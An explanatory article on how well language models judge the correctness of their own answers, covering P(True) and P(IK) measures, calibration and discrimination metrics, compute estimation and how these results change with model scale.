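# How language models' ability to check their own answers changes with pretraining compute

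## What self-verification is and how it is measured

Self-verification is a language model's judgment of whether its own answer is correct. The model writes an answer to a question. A second prompt shows the same model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is right. Researchers call the model the generator when it writes the answer and the verifier when it judges it. The verdict can be a yes or no, a mark out of ten, or a probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether its proposed answer was true or false and measured the probability it gave to the option "True". They called this probability P(True), and several later experiments use a version of it.

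Self-verification could plausibly work because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. Finding the two factors of 2,491 takes a fair amount of trial and error, while confirming that 47 × 53 gives 2,491 takes one multiplication. A model might manage the multiplication reliably and the factoring only now and then. But a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will write that date, and has only the same wrong date to check it against.

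### Uses of the judgment

A model that can tell which of its answers are doubtful can withhold them, which the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) calls abstaining. The model has to abstain selectively, since refusing every question would avoid mistakes but help nobody. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule rewards guessing if it gives mistakes and abstentions the same score.

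*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tests self-verification on multiple-choice questions against a confidence score that takes less compute, based on the average log-probability per token the model gives each option. It measures how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 0.886 with self-verification and 0.555 with the log-probability score. On TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, the gap narrowed to 0.667 against 0.593. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, self-verification did worse than the log-probability score, at 0.494 against 0.614, so the extra compute is not always worthwhile.

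A program can also sample several answers to one question and use the verdicts to choose among them. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a vote in which each answer's weight depends on its P(True). On average across nine models and four reasoning benchmarks, a weighted vote over 10 answers did as well as an ordinary majority vote over 18.6.

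The same filter can select training data. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) took questions that came without answers and sampled up to eight solutions to each from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. The same model then checked every solution in three ways. In the strictest setting, each check ran five times, and a solution had to pass all fifteen. Training on the solutions that passed raised the model's score by 10.0 points on AIME26 and 6.7 points on HMMT, two mathematics competitions. In coding, training on the unfiltered solutions made the model worse.

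*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that human labels are expensive and may carry little signal where models outperform people. A stronger model could do the labelling, but the developers of the strongest model don't have a stronger one to use. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) calls the problem of accurately supervising ever more powerful models "scalable oversight". In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the developers needed labels for mathematical proofs that a model had written, but manual annotation became slower as the problems grew harder. In the last two rounds of training, an automated pipeline of repeated model checks replaced the human annotators entirely. If such a verifier makes consistent errors, there are no human labels to reveal them.

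### Base models, sampling and prompts

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason at length.

This distinction matters because post-training can disturb the probabilities that self-verification relies on. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined a model that Anthropic had tuned on human preferences. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated until the researchers made them all less extreme with a single fixed adjustment. Song and colleagues used base models in their main experiments to avoid such effects, and their results were noisier when they repeated some of the work on instruction-tuned models.

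That fixed adjustment was a change of temperature, a setting that also affects how a model generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. At temperature 1, it draws using the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. If a model gives two candidates 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle every run gives the same answer.

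Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question at temperature 0.7. Sampling at a nonzero temperature lets the answers differ, which is necessary for choosing among them.

A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may well continue a bare question with another question. Researchers therefore use a "few-shot prompt", which puts a few solved examples before the real question so that the model continues the pattern. Song and colleagues used four examples both for answering and for judging, and Kadavath and colleagues used as many as twenty.

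### Estimating pretraining compute

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that go into pretraining. Developers often don't publish it, but a short formula gives a fair estimate:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of 6 by counting operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding 4 more.

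In the estimate, Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and encode their positions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, uses the same arithmetic and ignores the attention operation, which combines information across tokens, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used for notable models, cautions in its *Estimation* documentation that only active parameters belong in the formula for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token.

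Kadavath and colleagues studied four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each of which Anthropic had pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Their pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, was about 4.1 × 10²¹, 1.5 × 10²², 6.1 × 10²² and 2.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, respectively. Because the number of tokens was the same for every model, compute and parameter count both grow by a factor of 65 from the smallest model to the largest. Comparing these four models therefore cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of size.

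### Calibration and discrimination

A verifier is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the answers are right. For example, if it gives a probability of 70% to each of ten answers, seven of them should be right. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions by probability into ten bins with equal numbers in each, take the absolute difference between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average these differences. With two bins of ten answers, a verifier might give 90% to each answer in one bin, where seven are right, and 60% to each answer in the other, where five are right. The differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15.

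Discrimination is the ability to score correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, there are four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

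The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean of (p − c)², where p is the stated probability and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower is better. For the same four answers, the squares are 0.01, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.175. A verifier that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

A verifier can be well calibrated without discriminating between correct and incorrect answers, or discriminate well while being poorly calibrated. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a verifier that gives every answer a probability of 0.6 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between answers. A second verifier that gives 0.3 to every correct answer and 0.2 to every incorrect one has a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but its ECE is 0.50 and its Brier score is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from a constant prediction of 0.5. A few labelled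 examples would be enough to fix the second verifier by mapping 0.3 to "right" and 0.2 to "wrong", but no remapping can help the first one discriminate, because it gives every answer the same probability.

Kadavath and colleagues found a milder case of good ranking with poor calibration when they trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), the probability that it would answer a question correctly, from the question alone. After training only on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.987, and cut the Brier score to 0.042, so much of the original error was probably due to poor calibration.

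Brier scores are also hard to compare across model sizes because they depend on how often the generator is right. A verifier that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can still state the generator's average accuracy every time. This strategy gets a Brier score of 0.25 if the generator is right half the time, but a better score of 0.0475 if it is right only 5% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the small models failed so often that a low Brier score was nearly automatic.

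Plain accuracy has the same weakness. If 95% of the generator's answers are correct, a verifier that approves everything is 95% accurate. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes labels that are mostly "incorrect" early in training and mostly "correct" later, and its method puts equal numbers of each in every training batch. AUROC doesn't have this particular problem, because each comparison pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer.

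### Telling questions apart, and telling answers apart

AUROC measured across questions can be high even when filtering the answers to each question by the verifier's score doesn't improve accuracy. For example, suppose a model always answers five of ten questions correctly and the other five incorrectly, and we sample four answers to each. Suppose also that the verifier scores answers only by how familiar the question is, and that the familiar questions are the five the model gets right. All 20 correct answers then score higher than all 20 incorrect ones, so the AUROC is 1.0. But the four answers to each question have the same score, so filtering them leaves accuracy at 50%.

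This score has perfect between-question discrimination, since it shows which questions the model is likely to get right. It has no within-question discrimination, which is the ability to tell right from wrong among several answers to one question. The score would be ideal for abstaining, because the model could decline exactly the five questions it fails, but it is no help in choosing among samples. If it were used to filter training data with one cut-off for all questions, it would keep only correct answers, but they would all be to questions the model already answers correctly.

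In the previous example, no question has both right and wrong answers, so even a perfect verifier would gain nothing. Taubenfeld and colleagues use a version in which a verifier could help. Their imaginary model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and every answer gets a score of 0.95 if the question is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. The score is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its AUROC is 0.95. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so using it to choose among them is no better than choosing at random. With ten answers to each question, a perfect verifier would find a correct one for about 40% of the hard questions and almost all of the easy ones, raising overall accuracy from 50% to about 70%.

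To measure how well a model can tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question, Taubenfeld and colleagues pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and count how often the correct answer has the higher score. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong yield no pairs. Of the four scoring methods they tried, having models rate their own answers as 0 or 1 gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.005 after rescaling, but the correct answer had the higher rating in only 52.2% of pairs. P(True) had a worse ECE, 0.030, but was the most useful of the four for weighting votes. It scored the correct answer higher in 62.3% of pairs, which is still not a high rate.

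The gap also appears when one model judges another. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the top-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Most of the variation in the scores (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference) was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. The figures don't carry over to self-verification, since GPT-5 was judging other models' answers, but variation between prompts can raise the overall correlation there in the same way.

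### What "improves with scale" can mean

Researchers who write that verification improves with scale may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Even the simplest claim about self-verification, that larger models judge their own answers more accurately, is hard to interpret because a larger model also produces different answers. It makes fewer mistakes, and those it still makes may be harder to spot. Song and colleagues expect the few remaining errors of a generator that is already 99% accurate to be subtle. A model could therefore become much better at verifying answers in general while improving little at judging its own.

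A stronger claim is that verification improves faster than generation. Kadavath and colleagues suggest this for their models because answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more often correct than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Comparing their rates of improvement requires a common scale, however, and there is no natural one. Suppose a smaller model answers 40% of questions correctly and judges 70% of answers correctly, while a larger model answers 60% correctly and judges 80% correctly. In percentage points, generation has improved twice as much as verification. As a share of errors removed, they have improved equally, since generation errors fell by a third, from 60% to 40%, and verification errors also fell by a third, from 30% to 20%.

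The remaining claim is that filtering answers by the model's own judgment recovers a larger share of the generator's remaining errors in larger models. For example, if a small model's accuracy rises from 40% to 46% when it filters its own answers, it has gained 6 of a possible 60 points, or 10%. A large model that goes from 90% to 93% has gained only 3 points, but that is 30% of the possible 10.

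Song and colleagues call the raw gain the generation–verification gap, or GV-gap, and their relative GV-gap expresses it as a share of the room left for improvement. They found that the relative GV-gap rises with pretraining compute under some ways of asking for the verdict, but they saw no similar trend in the raw gain. Both versions compare answers to the same question, so a model that only gets better at recognising familiar questions can raise its AUROC over a whole benchmark without changing its GV-gap.

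## Judging a given answer in Anthropic's P(True) experiments

The claim that larger language models are better at checking their own answers comes mainly from Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. Their long-term aim was honest AI systems, and a system can't report its confidence honestly unless it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. They used four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and left out smaller models because they did poorly on many of the tasks.

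Anthropic's experiments built up to self-verification in three steps. The models first chose among answers that people had written, then judged such answers one at a time, and finally judged their own answers.

### Calibration on answers written by people

In the multiple-choice tests, the prompt lists lettered options after the question, and the model's next-token prediction gives each letter a probability. A model that had to write the answer out might instead divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so no single figure would show how confident it is that the answer is Washington.

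With this format, calibration improved with model size in almost every case on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. The largest models were also well calibrated on MMLU, which covers academic subjects from mathematics to law, and on LogiQA, a set of logic problems they found difficult. Larger models can do worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but Kadavath and colleagues did not see that pattern when the model could read the options before choosing.

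However, calibration error can fall even if a model gets no better at judging its own answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that state their confidence in words or numbers. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Calibration error fell with size because accuracy rose towards that nearly fixed level. For example, if a model always states 90% confidence, its calibration error drops from 0.40 to 0.10 as its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, even though its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

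That explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's multiple-choice results very well. The calibration charts include the probabilities of all the options, sorted into ten groups of equal size, and the largest models' probabilities tended to match the observed frequencies. If a model always gave its top option 90%, the middle of such a chart would be empty. Kadavath and colleagues also found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across BIG Bench tasks.

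Self-verification requires a model to judge a single answer, not just compare several options. Replacing a multiple-choice option with "none of the above" worsened accuracy and calibration, so the researchers turned to True/False questions. For each multiple-choice question, they asked the model to judge the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer separately. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on the BIG Bench version, except for probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Accuracy and calibration both improved with model capability.

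This test is easier to interpret than most of what follows. The answers came from the benchmark, so a larger model did not have to judge the subtler mistakes that a better generator makes. Each question also appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model could get more than half of them right only by telling the two answers apart. A verifier that looked only at the question would have given both answers the same probability and got exactly half right.

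### From a sampled answer to P(True)

To get P(True) for a model's own answer, the researchers sample an answer at temperature 1. They then put the question and the answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False" and stops just before the verdict. They read the probabilities the model gives to the two options, so the model doesn't need to write anything.

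A little probability usually goes to other tokens. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, remove it by dividing by the total for the two options:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If a model gives 54% to A, 36% to B and 10% to everything else, P(True) is 0.6.

Kadavath and colleagues applied the procedure to five tasks, three of which have short answers. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, Lambada has the model fill in a word missing from a passage, and the third task is a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems that range from one-digit sums to five-digit addition and three-digit multiplication. The other two tasks need longer answers. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the model judges a whole written solution. For HumanEval, the model writes short programs. The researchers also collected 8,000 Python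 functions with tests from GitHub, but used these mainly in the P(IK) experiments.

Anthropic's researchers expected a model's own answers to be harder to judge than the answers in the True/False test. A wrong option picked at random in that test can be absurd, as in the paper's example, where the choices for the first president of the United States include Michael Jackson. A wrong answer sampled from the model is one it rated as at least somewhat likely, such as James Monroe for the third president. The model may also be overconfident about its own samples. It can't correct for this by lowering its confidence in text it wrote, since normally nothing explicitly marks whether the tokens in its prompt came from the model or from someone else.

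When Kadavath and colleagues gave no solved examples from the task itself, P(True) was poorly calibrated and lay near 50% for a typical answer. On arithmetic, the 52-billion-parameter model gave almost every answer, right or wrong, a P(True) above 50%. Samples from smaller models were easier for verifiers of every size to judge.

### How the results change with size

Kadavath and colleagues found that self-verification improved with model size in almost all cases, though the improvement was not equally clear on all three of their measures. They report the P(True) size trends only in graphs, so the direction is clear but the slope can only be estimated.

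AUROC is the most direct measure of discrimination. In one experiment, models of each size judged samples from models of every size. Larger verifiers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when each model judged its own samples. So verifiers improved enough with size to outweigh any increase in how hard the answers were to judge.

Kadavath and colleagues also measured conditional accuracy, which is the accuracy of the answers with P(True) above 0.5. For the 52-billion-parameter model, these answers were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. The difference between conditional and overall accuracy grew with model size. This measure is practical because it shows what a user would gain if the model withheld every answer it rated more likely wrong than right.

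Brier scores improved with model size, as expected, on the tasks where even the small models were often right, but improved little or not at all on HumanEval, GSM8K and arithmetic. The paper gives the most attention to HumanEval.

### Why Brier scores did not fall on code

The small models' programs were almost always wrong, so a verifier could get a very good Brier score by predicting failure every time. In general, if the generator's accuracy is a, a verifier that assigns every answer a probability a of being correct gets a Brier score of a(1 − a).

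The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a small model writes a correct program 2% of the time and gives every program a P(True) of 0.02. Its Brier score is about 0.02 and its AUROC is 0.5. A large model writes a correct program 30% of the time, and gives correct programs a P(True) of 0.7 and incorrect ones 0.2. Its AUROC is 1, but its Brier score is 0.055, nearly three times as bad as the small model's.

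One remedy is to measure how much the verifier improves on the constant prediction. In the example, the constant prediction would score 0.21 for the large model. The large model's verifier removes 74% of that error, while the small model's verifier removes none of its own baseline error. Kadavath and colleagues also report AUROC, which avoids the problem but can be noisy when only a few programs are correct, because it then depends on those few.

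Calibration curves have the same problem, because the small models could look well calibrated on GSM8K, HumanEval and arithmetic just because they predicted failure and nearly always failed. Their good calibration is therefore weak evidence that they could verify answers, and a flat Brier trend on these tasks is equally weak evidence that verification stopped improving.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a different signal, the entropy of 200 sampled answers to each question, which is higher when the answers are more varied. They expected a model that knew the answer to repeat itself. But on HumanEval's coding problems, the AUROC of this signal fell as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different correct programs. P(True) has an advantage here in principle, because the model judges the program itself, so two very different solutions can both get a high score.

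### The argument that verification improves faster

Kadavath and colleagues conclude that "verification improves faster than generation quality in this context", for two reasons. First, self-verification improved even though the samples were improving too. If a model improved at generating and verifying answers at the same pace, one might expect its mistakes to become harder to spot about as quickly as it got better at spotting them, so self-verification would stay flat. Second, the difference between conditional and overall accuracy widened.

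The first reason supports a somewhat weaker claim. A rising AUROC shows that the verifier's gains more than made up for the greater difficulty of its task, but it can't show whether verification or generation improved faster, because the two abilities have no common scale. The paper's closing discussion makes the more cautious claim that verification has "an advantage over generation".

The difference between conditional and overall accuracy can change even if the verifier discriminates equally well, because it also depends on other factors, including the generator's overall accuracy and the 0.5 cut-off. Suppose a verifier gives two correct answers 0.9 and 0.8, and two incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.6. The ranking is perfect, but all four answers pass the cut-off, so conditional and overall accuracy are both 50%. If every score were 0.25 lower, the ranking would be the same, but only the two correct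 answers would pass, and conditional accuracy would be 100%. Since larger models tended to be better calibrated, some of the widening in the difference could come from scores moving to the correct side of 0.5.

Conditional accuracy also doesn't measure how many answers the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepted only one answer in fifty could have high conditional accuracy but be nearly useless to someone who needed answers to most questions.

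Pooling the questions is a more serious problem, because it mixes distinguishing questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong with distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. For example, half the questions in a benchmark might be on familiar topics and half on unfamiliar ones. A small model answers 60% of the familiar questions and 20% of the unfamiliar ones correctly, and gives every answer a P(True) above 0.5, so its overall and conditional accuracy are both 40%. A larger model gets 90% and 30% right, for an overall accuracy of 60%. Its P(True) is above 0.5 exactly when the topic is familiar, so its conditional accuracy is 90%. The difference between the two accuracies has grown from zero to 30 percentage points, even though the larger model's P(True) only separates familiar topics from unfamiliar ones.

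The paper's summary graph shows how much accuracy improves when one keeps only the questions where a randomly sampled answer got a P(True) above 0.5. Each question contributes a single answer, so the graph never compares two answers to the same question. The improvement in accuracy could therefore grow even if models got no better at verification, in the sense of looking at an answer and finding out whether it is right.

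P(True) probably measures more than familiarity, though. The True/False test on human-written answers required models to tell apart two answers to the same question, and larger models did this better. Taubenfeld and colleagues provide some evidence about models' own answers. They took 90 answers from three instruction-tuned models, each with either the highest or the lowest confidence score among three answers to the same question. Two doctoral students, who could not see the scores, found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence answers and 33% of the high-confidence ones. The scores evidently reflect something in the answers themselves. But these were post-trained models, and the experiment did not test whether the effect grows with model size.

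Kadavath and colleagues have good evidence that overall AUROC rises with model size when base models judge their own samples. It is still unclear how much of the rise comes from checking answers and how much from recognising questions.

### Does the trend hold in open models?

Follow-up work from 2026 only partly supports the finding that larger models are better at judging their own answers. It finds an improvement among the smaller models in one family, but no steady improvement above about 7 billion parameters and no clear relation to size across families. None of these experiments is a full replication, which would need base models of several sizes from one family, free-form answers sampled at temperature 1, and the same True/False question.

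Phalod comes closest to finding the original trend. On ARC-Challenge, self-verification AUROC was 0.886 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.765 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average log-probability score did no better for the larger model, so its right and wrong answers were not easier to separate by every method. On TruthfulQA, self-verification AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.667 with the default prompt, but only from 0.620 to 0.665 with a prompt that presented the task as an audit. Both Qwen models were instruction-tuned, and they judged options that people had written.

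Phalod's other models fit the pattern less well. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.525 on ARC-Challenge, and the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation reached 0.463. But both answered only about 28% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Neither result is a good test of scale, because a model that is mostly guessing has little knowledge to check its answers against.

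The best evidence for larger Qwen2.5 models comes from *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026), which studied whether models can resist wrong answers from their peers. That ability depends on how well a model's own signals predict whether its first answer was right. Hu used the best of several signals, including the model's stated confidence and measures based on token probabilities. AUROC was close to chance at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.78 at 7 billion, and between 0.73 and 0.83 at 14 and 32 billion. At 72 billion, it was 0.81 on ARC-Challenge but 0.67 on TruthfulQA.

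Hu and Phalod disagree about the smallest model, possibly because Hu's signals did not include a True/False verdict. AUROC is roughly flat above 7 billion parameters, but a modest upward trend could easily go unnoticed. Each test had 200 questions, which gives an AUROC near 0.8 a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05.

The AUROC of numerical self-ratings does not rise steadily over the same range either. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models rated their confidence between 0 and 1. With the smallest share of questions that have several correct answers, the AUROC was 0.670 at 14 billion parameters, 0.724 at 32 billion and 0.671 at 72 billion. When the models also saw other candidate answers, the figures were 0.749, 0.726 and 0.744.

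Kapikiran and colleagues argue more strongly that self-verification doesn't depend on size. They measured P(True) on free-form answers from four open models and GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published. Each model gave its most likely answer instead of a randomly sampled one. The table shows accuracy followed by the AUROC of P(True).

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
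| GPT-4.1 | 65%, 0.71 | 56%, 0.62 | 42%, 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60%, 0.51 | 60%, 0.51 | 40%, 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61%, 0.73 | 48%, 0.66 | 31%, 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (about 4B) | 48%, 0.71 | 38%, 0.67 | 19%, 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 36%, 0.57 | 35%, 0.67 | 20%, 0.65 |

Accuracy generally rises with model size, but AUROC does not. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral model has a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1 on MMLU and MedMCQA, although it gets far fewer questions right.

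However, these figures are a poor guide to the effect of pretraining compute, because the models come from different developers or were trained with different recipes, so they differ in training data and post-training as well as size. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) is no better than guessing on any of the three tasks, but the average log-probability per token of its answers reaches an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, so the prompt failed to elicit some available information about correctness. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained this model to reason before answering, whereas the test measures the probability of an immediate verdict.

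The prompt also differs from Anthropic's in asking whether an answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a model could reasonably reject a correct answer for being uninformative. GPT-OSS-120B graded all the answers, including its own, which adds some error to the labels used to compute every AUROC in the table.

The choice of task can matter as much as a several-fold change in model size. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA across the same open models. This 0.14 gap is slightly larger than the 0.12 gap Phalod found on ARC-Challenge between Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

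## Predicting success before answering in the P(IK) experiments

P(True) can be high because the answer looks right or because the question looks familiar. Anthropic's other main measure, P(IK), is based on the question alone. IK stands for "I know", and Kadavath and colleagues define P(IK) as the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when it samples at temperature 1. If a model names Thomas Jefferson as the third US president in 60% of its samples, its P(IK) for that question should be 0.6. Its P(True) should be near 1 for the answer "Thomas Jefferson" and near 0 for "James Monroe".

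Every answer to a question has the same P(IK), so the score can only distinguish between questions. But it is available before the model answers, so a program could use it to decide whether the model should answer, decline, or pass the question to a stronger model.

### Training the predictor

A base model has no built-in P(IK) output, so the researchers had to train one. They first tried teaching the model to state a percentage in words, hoping that a few solved examples in the prompt would help it on new kinds of task. Early experiments showed no major gains, so the researchers switched to a "value head", a small extra output that turns the model's internal state at a token into a single score.

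To make the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. For trivia, the prompt included ten solved examples, mainly to keep the answers in a format that a simple string comparison could grade. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". If the model predicts a probability p for this question, its total loss over the copies is

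−20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 20/30. The model therefore learns to predict the share of correct samples, even though each label is a plain yes or no. These labels are noisy, and the researchers found that they needed larger batches than usual.

They then fine-tuned the whole model together with the new head. The head produces a score at every token, but they trained it only at the last token of the question and read the score there at test time.

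P(IK) is a success rate, which is not quite the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked numbers at random. The paper credits this example to the AI researcher Owain Evans.

### Size trends and transfer to new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues first trained P(IK) on TriviaQA alone. The larger models were very well calibrated on held-out trivia questions, while the smallest had larger calibration errors. They also tested these models on arithmetic, Lambada and Python function synthesis, in which a model completes functions taken from GitHub. AUROC generally rose with model size on all three, so larger models were better at applying what they learned from trivia to unfamiliar tasks.

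The ability to rank trivia questions may have improved much less, at least near the top of the size range. Two 12-billion-parameter models the paper uses for a different comparison reached AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.872 on trivia, while the 52-billion-parameter model reached 0.864. The comparison is rough because the 12-billion-parameter models had different pretraining data and each model's score depends on which questions it can answer.

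The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model did after training on trivia alone, and after training on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and function synthesis together. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were correct.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
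| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Function synthesis | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A head trained only on trivia transferred surprisingly well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks. Training on four tasks produced large gains, which show that the model could have predicted its success on Lambada and function synthesis much better than the trivia-trained head did.

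Calibration was worst on Lambada, where the trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly every passage, including those it could complete. For example, if a model can complete 70% of the passages but always gives a P(IK) of 0.2, its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.04, or 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 0.5. The paper contains no explanation for the low scores. One plausible reason is that a passage with a missing word looks nothing like a trivia question, and the head's training data had no examples of the model completing such a passage correctly. Training on Lambada fixed the problem.

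GSM8K is the only task in the table that neither version trained on, so the rise in its score from 0.624 to 0.752 shows that more varied training improved transfer. Calibration on GSM8K also improved, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The researchers tested only their largest model on GSM8K because the problems were too hard for the smaller ones. As with P(True) on code, frequent failure makes the Brier scores on GSM8K look better than they should.

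### Source documents and hints

P(IK) training used only bare questions, but the model's scores also changed appropriately when the prompt included extra information. The 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The score rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

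Giving the model a relevant Wikipedia article raised P(IK) on average across TriviaQA, which comes with such articles. Shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. However, the comparison was between a relevant article and no article, so the model may have found the answer or just noticed a passage on the right topic.

A similar test on GSM8K is more informative because it included misleading text. The researchers added part of a worked solution to each problem as a hint, and P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of it. They also tried bad hints, which were the model's own attempts that ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints written for other problems. Bad hints produced lower P(IK) than good ones but still partly misled the models. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK).

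P(IK) starts to resemble self-verification when the prompt includes a hint. To score a bad hint below a good one, the model has to respond to something in the reasoning, and the faulty reasoning here was its own. The version trained on four tasks scored bad hints below good ones more consistently than the version trained on trivia.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A model could predict its own success fairly well by estimating how obscure each question is, without detecting anything about its own memory. It would give the rodeo question a low score because few people or models can answer it.

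To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Model A had seen a high-quality dataset four times, while model B had seen it once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Both models answered many of the same trivia questions correctly, so the researchers focused on 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

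| Which model got the questions right | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it could answer itself, though the differences were small, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given higher scores to whichever set of questions was easier. So P(IK) contains some information specific to the model.

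The researchers then fine-tuned each model twice, once to predict its own success and once to predict the other model's. The table gives the AUROC of each combination.

| | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

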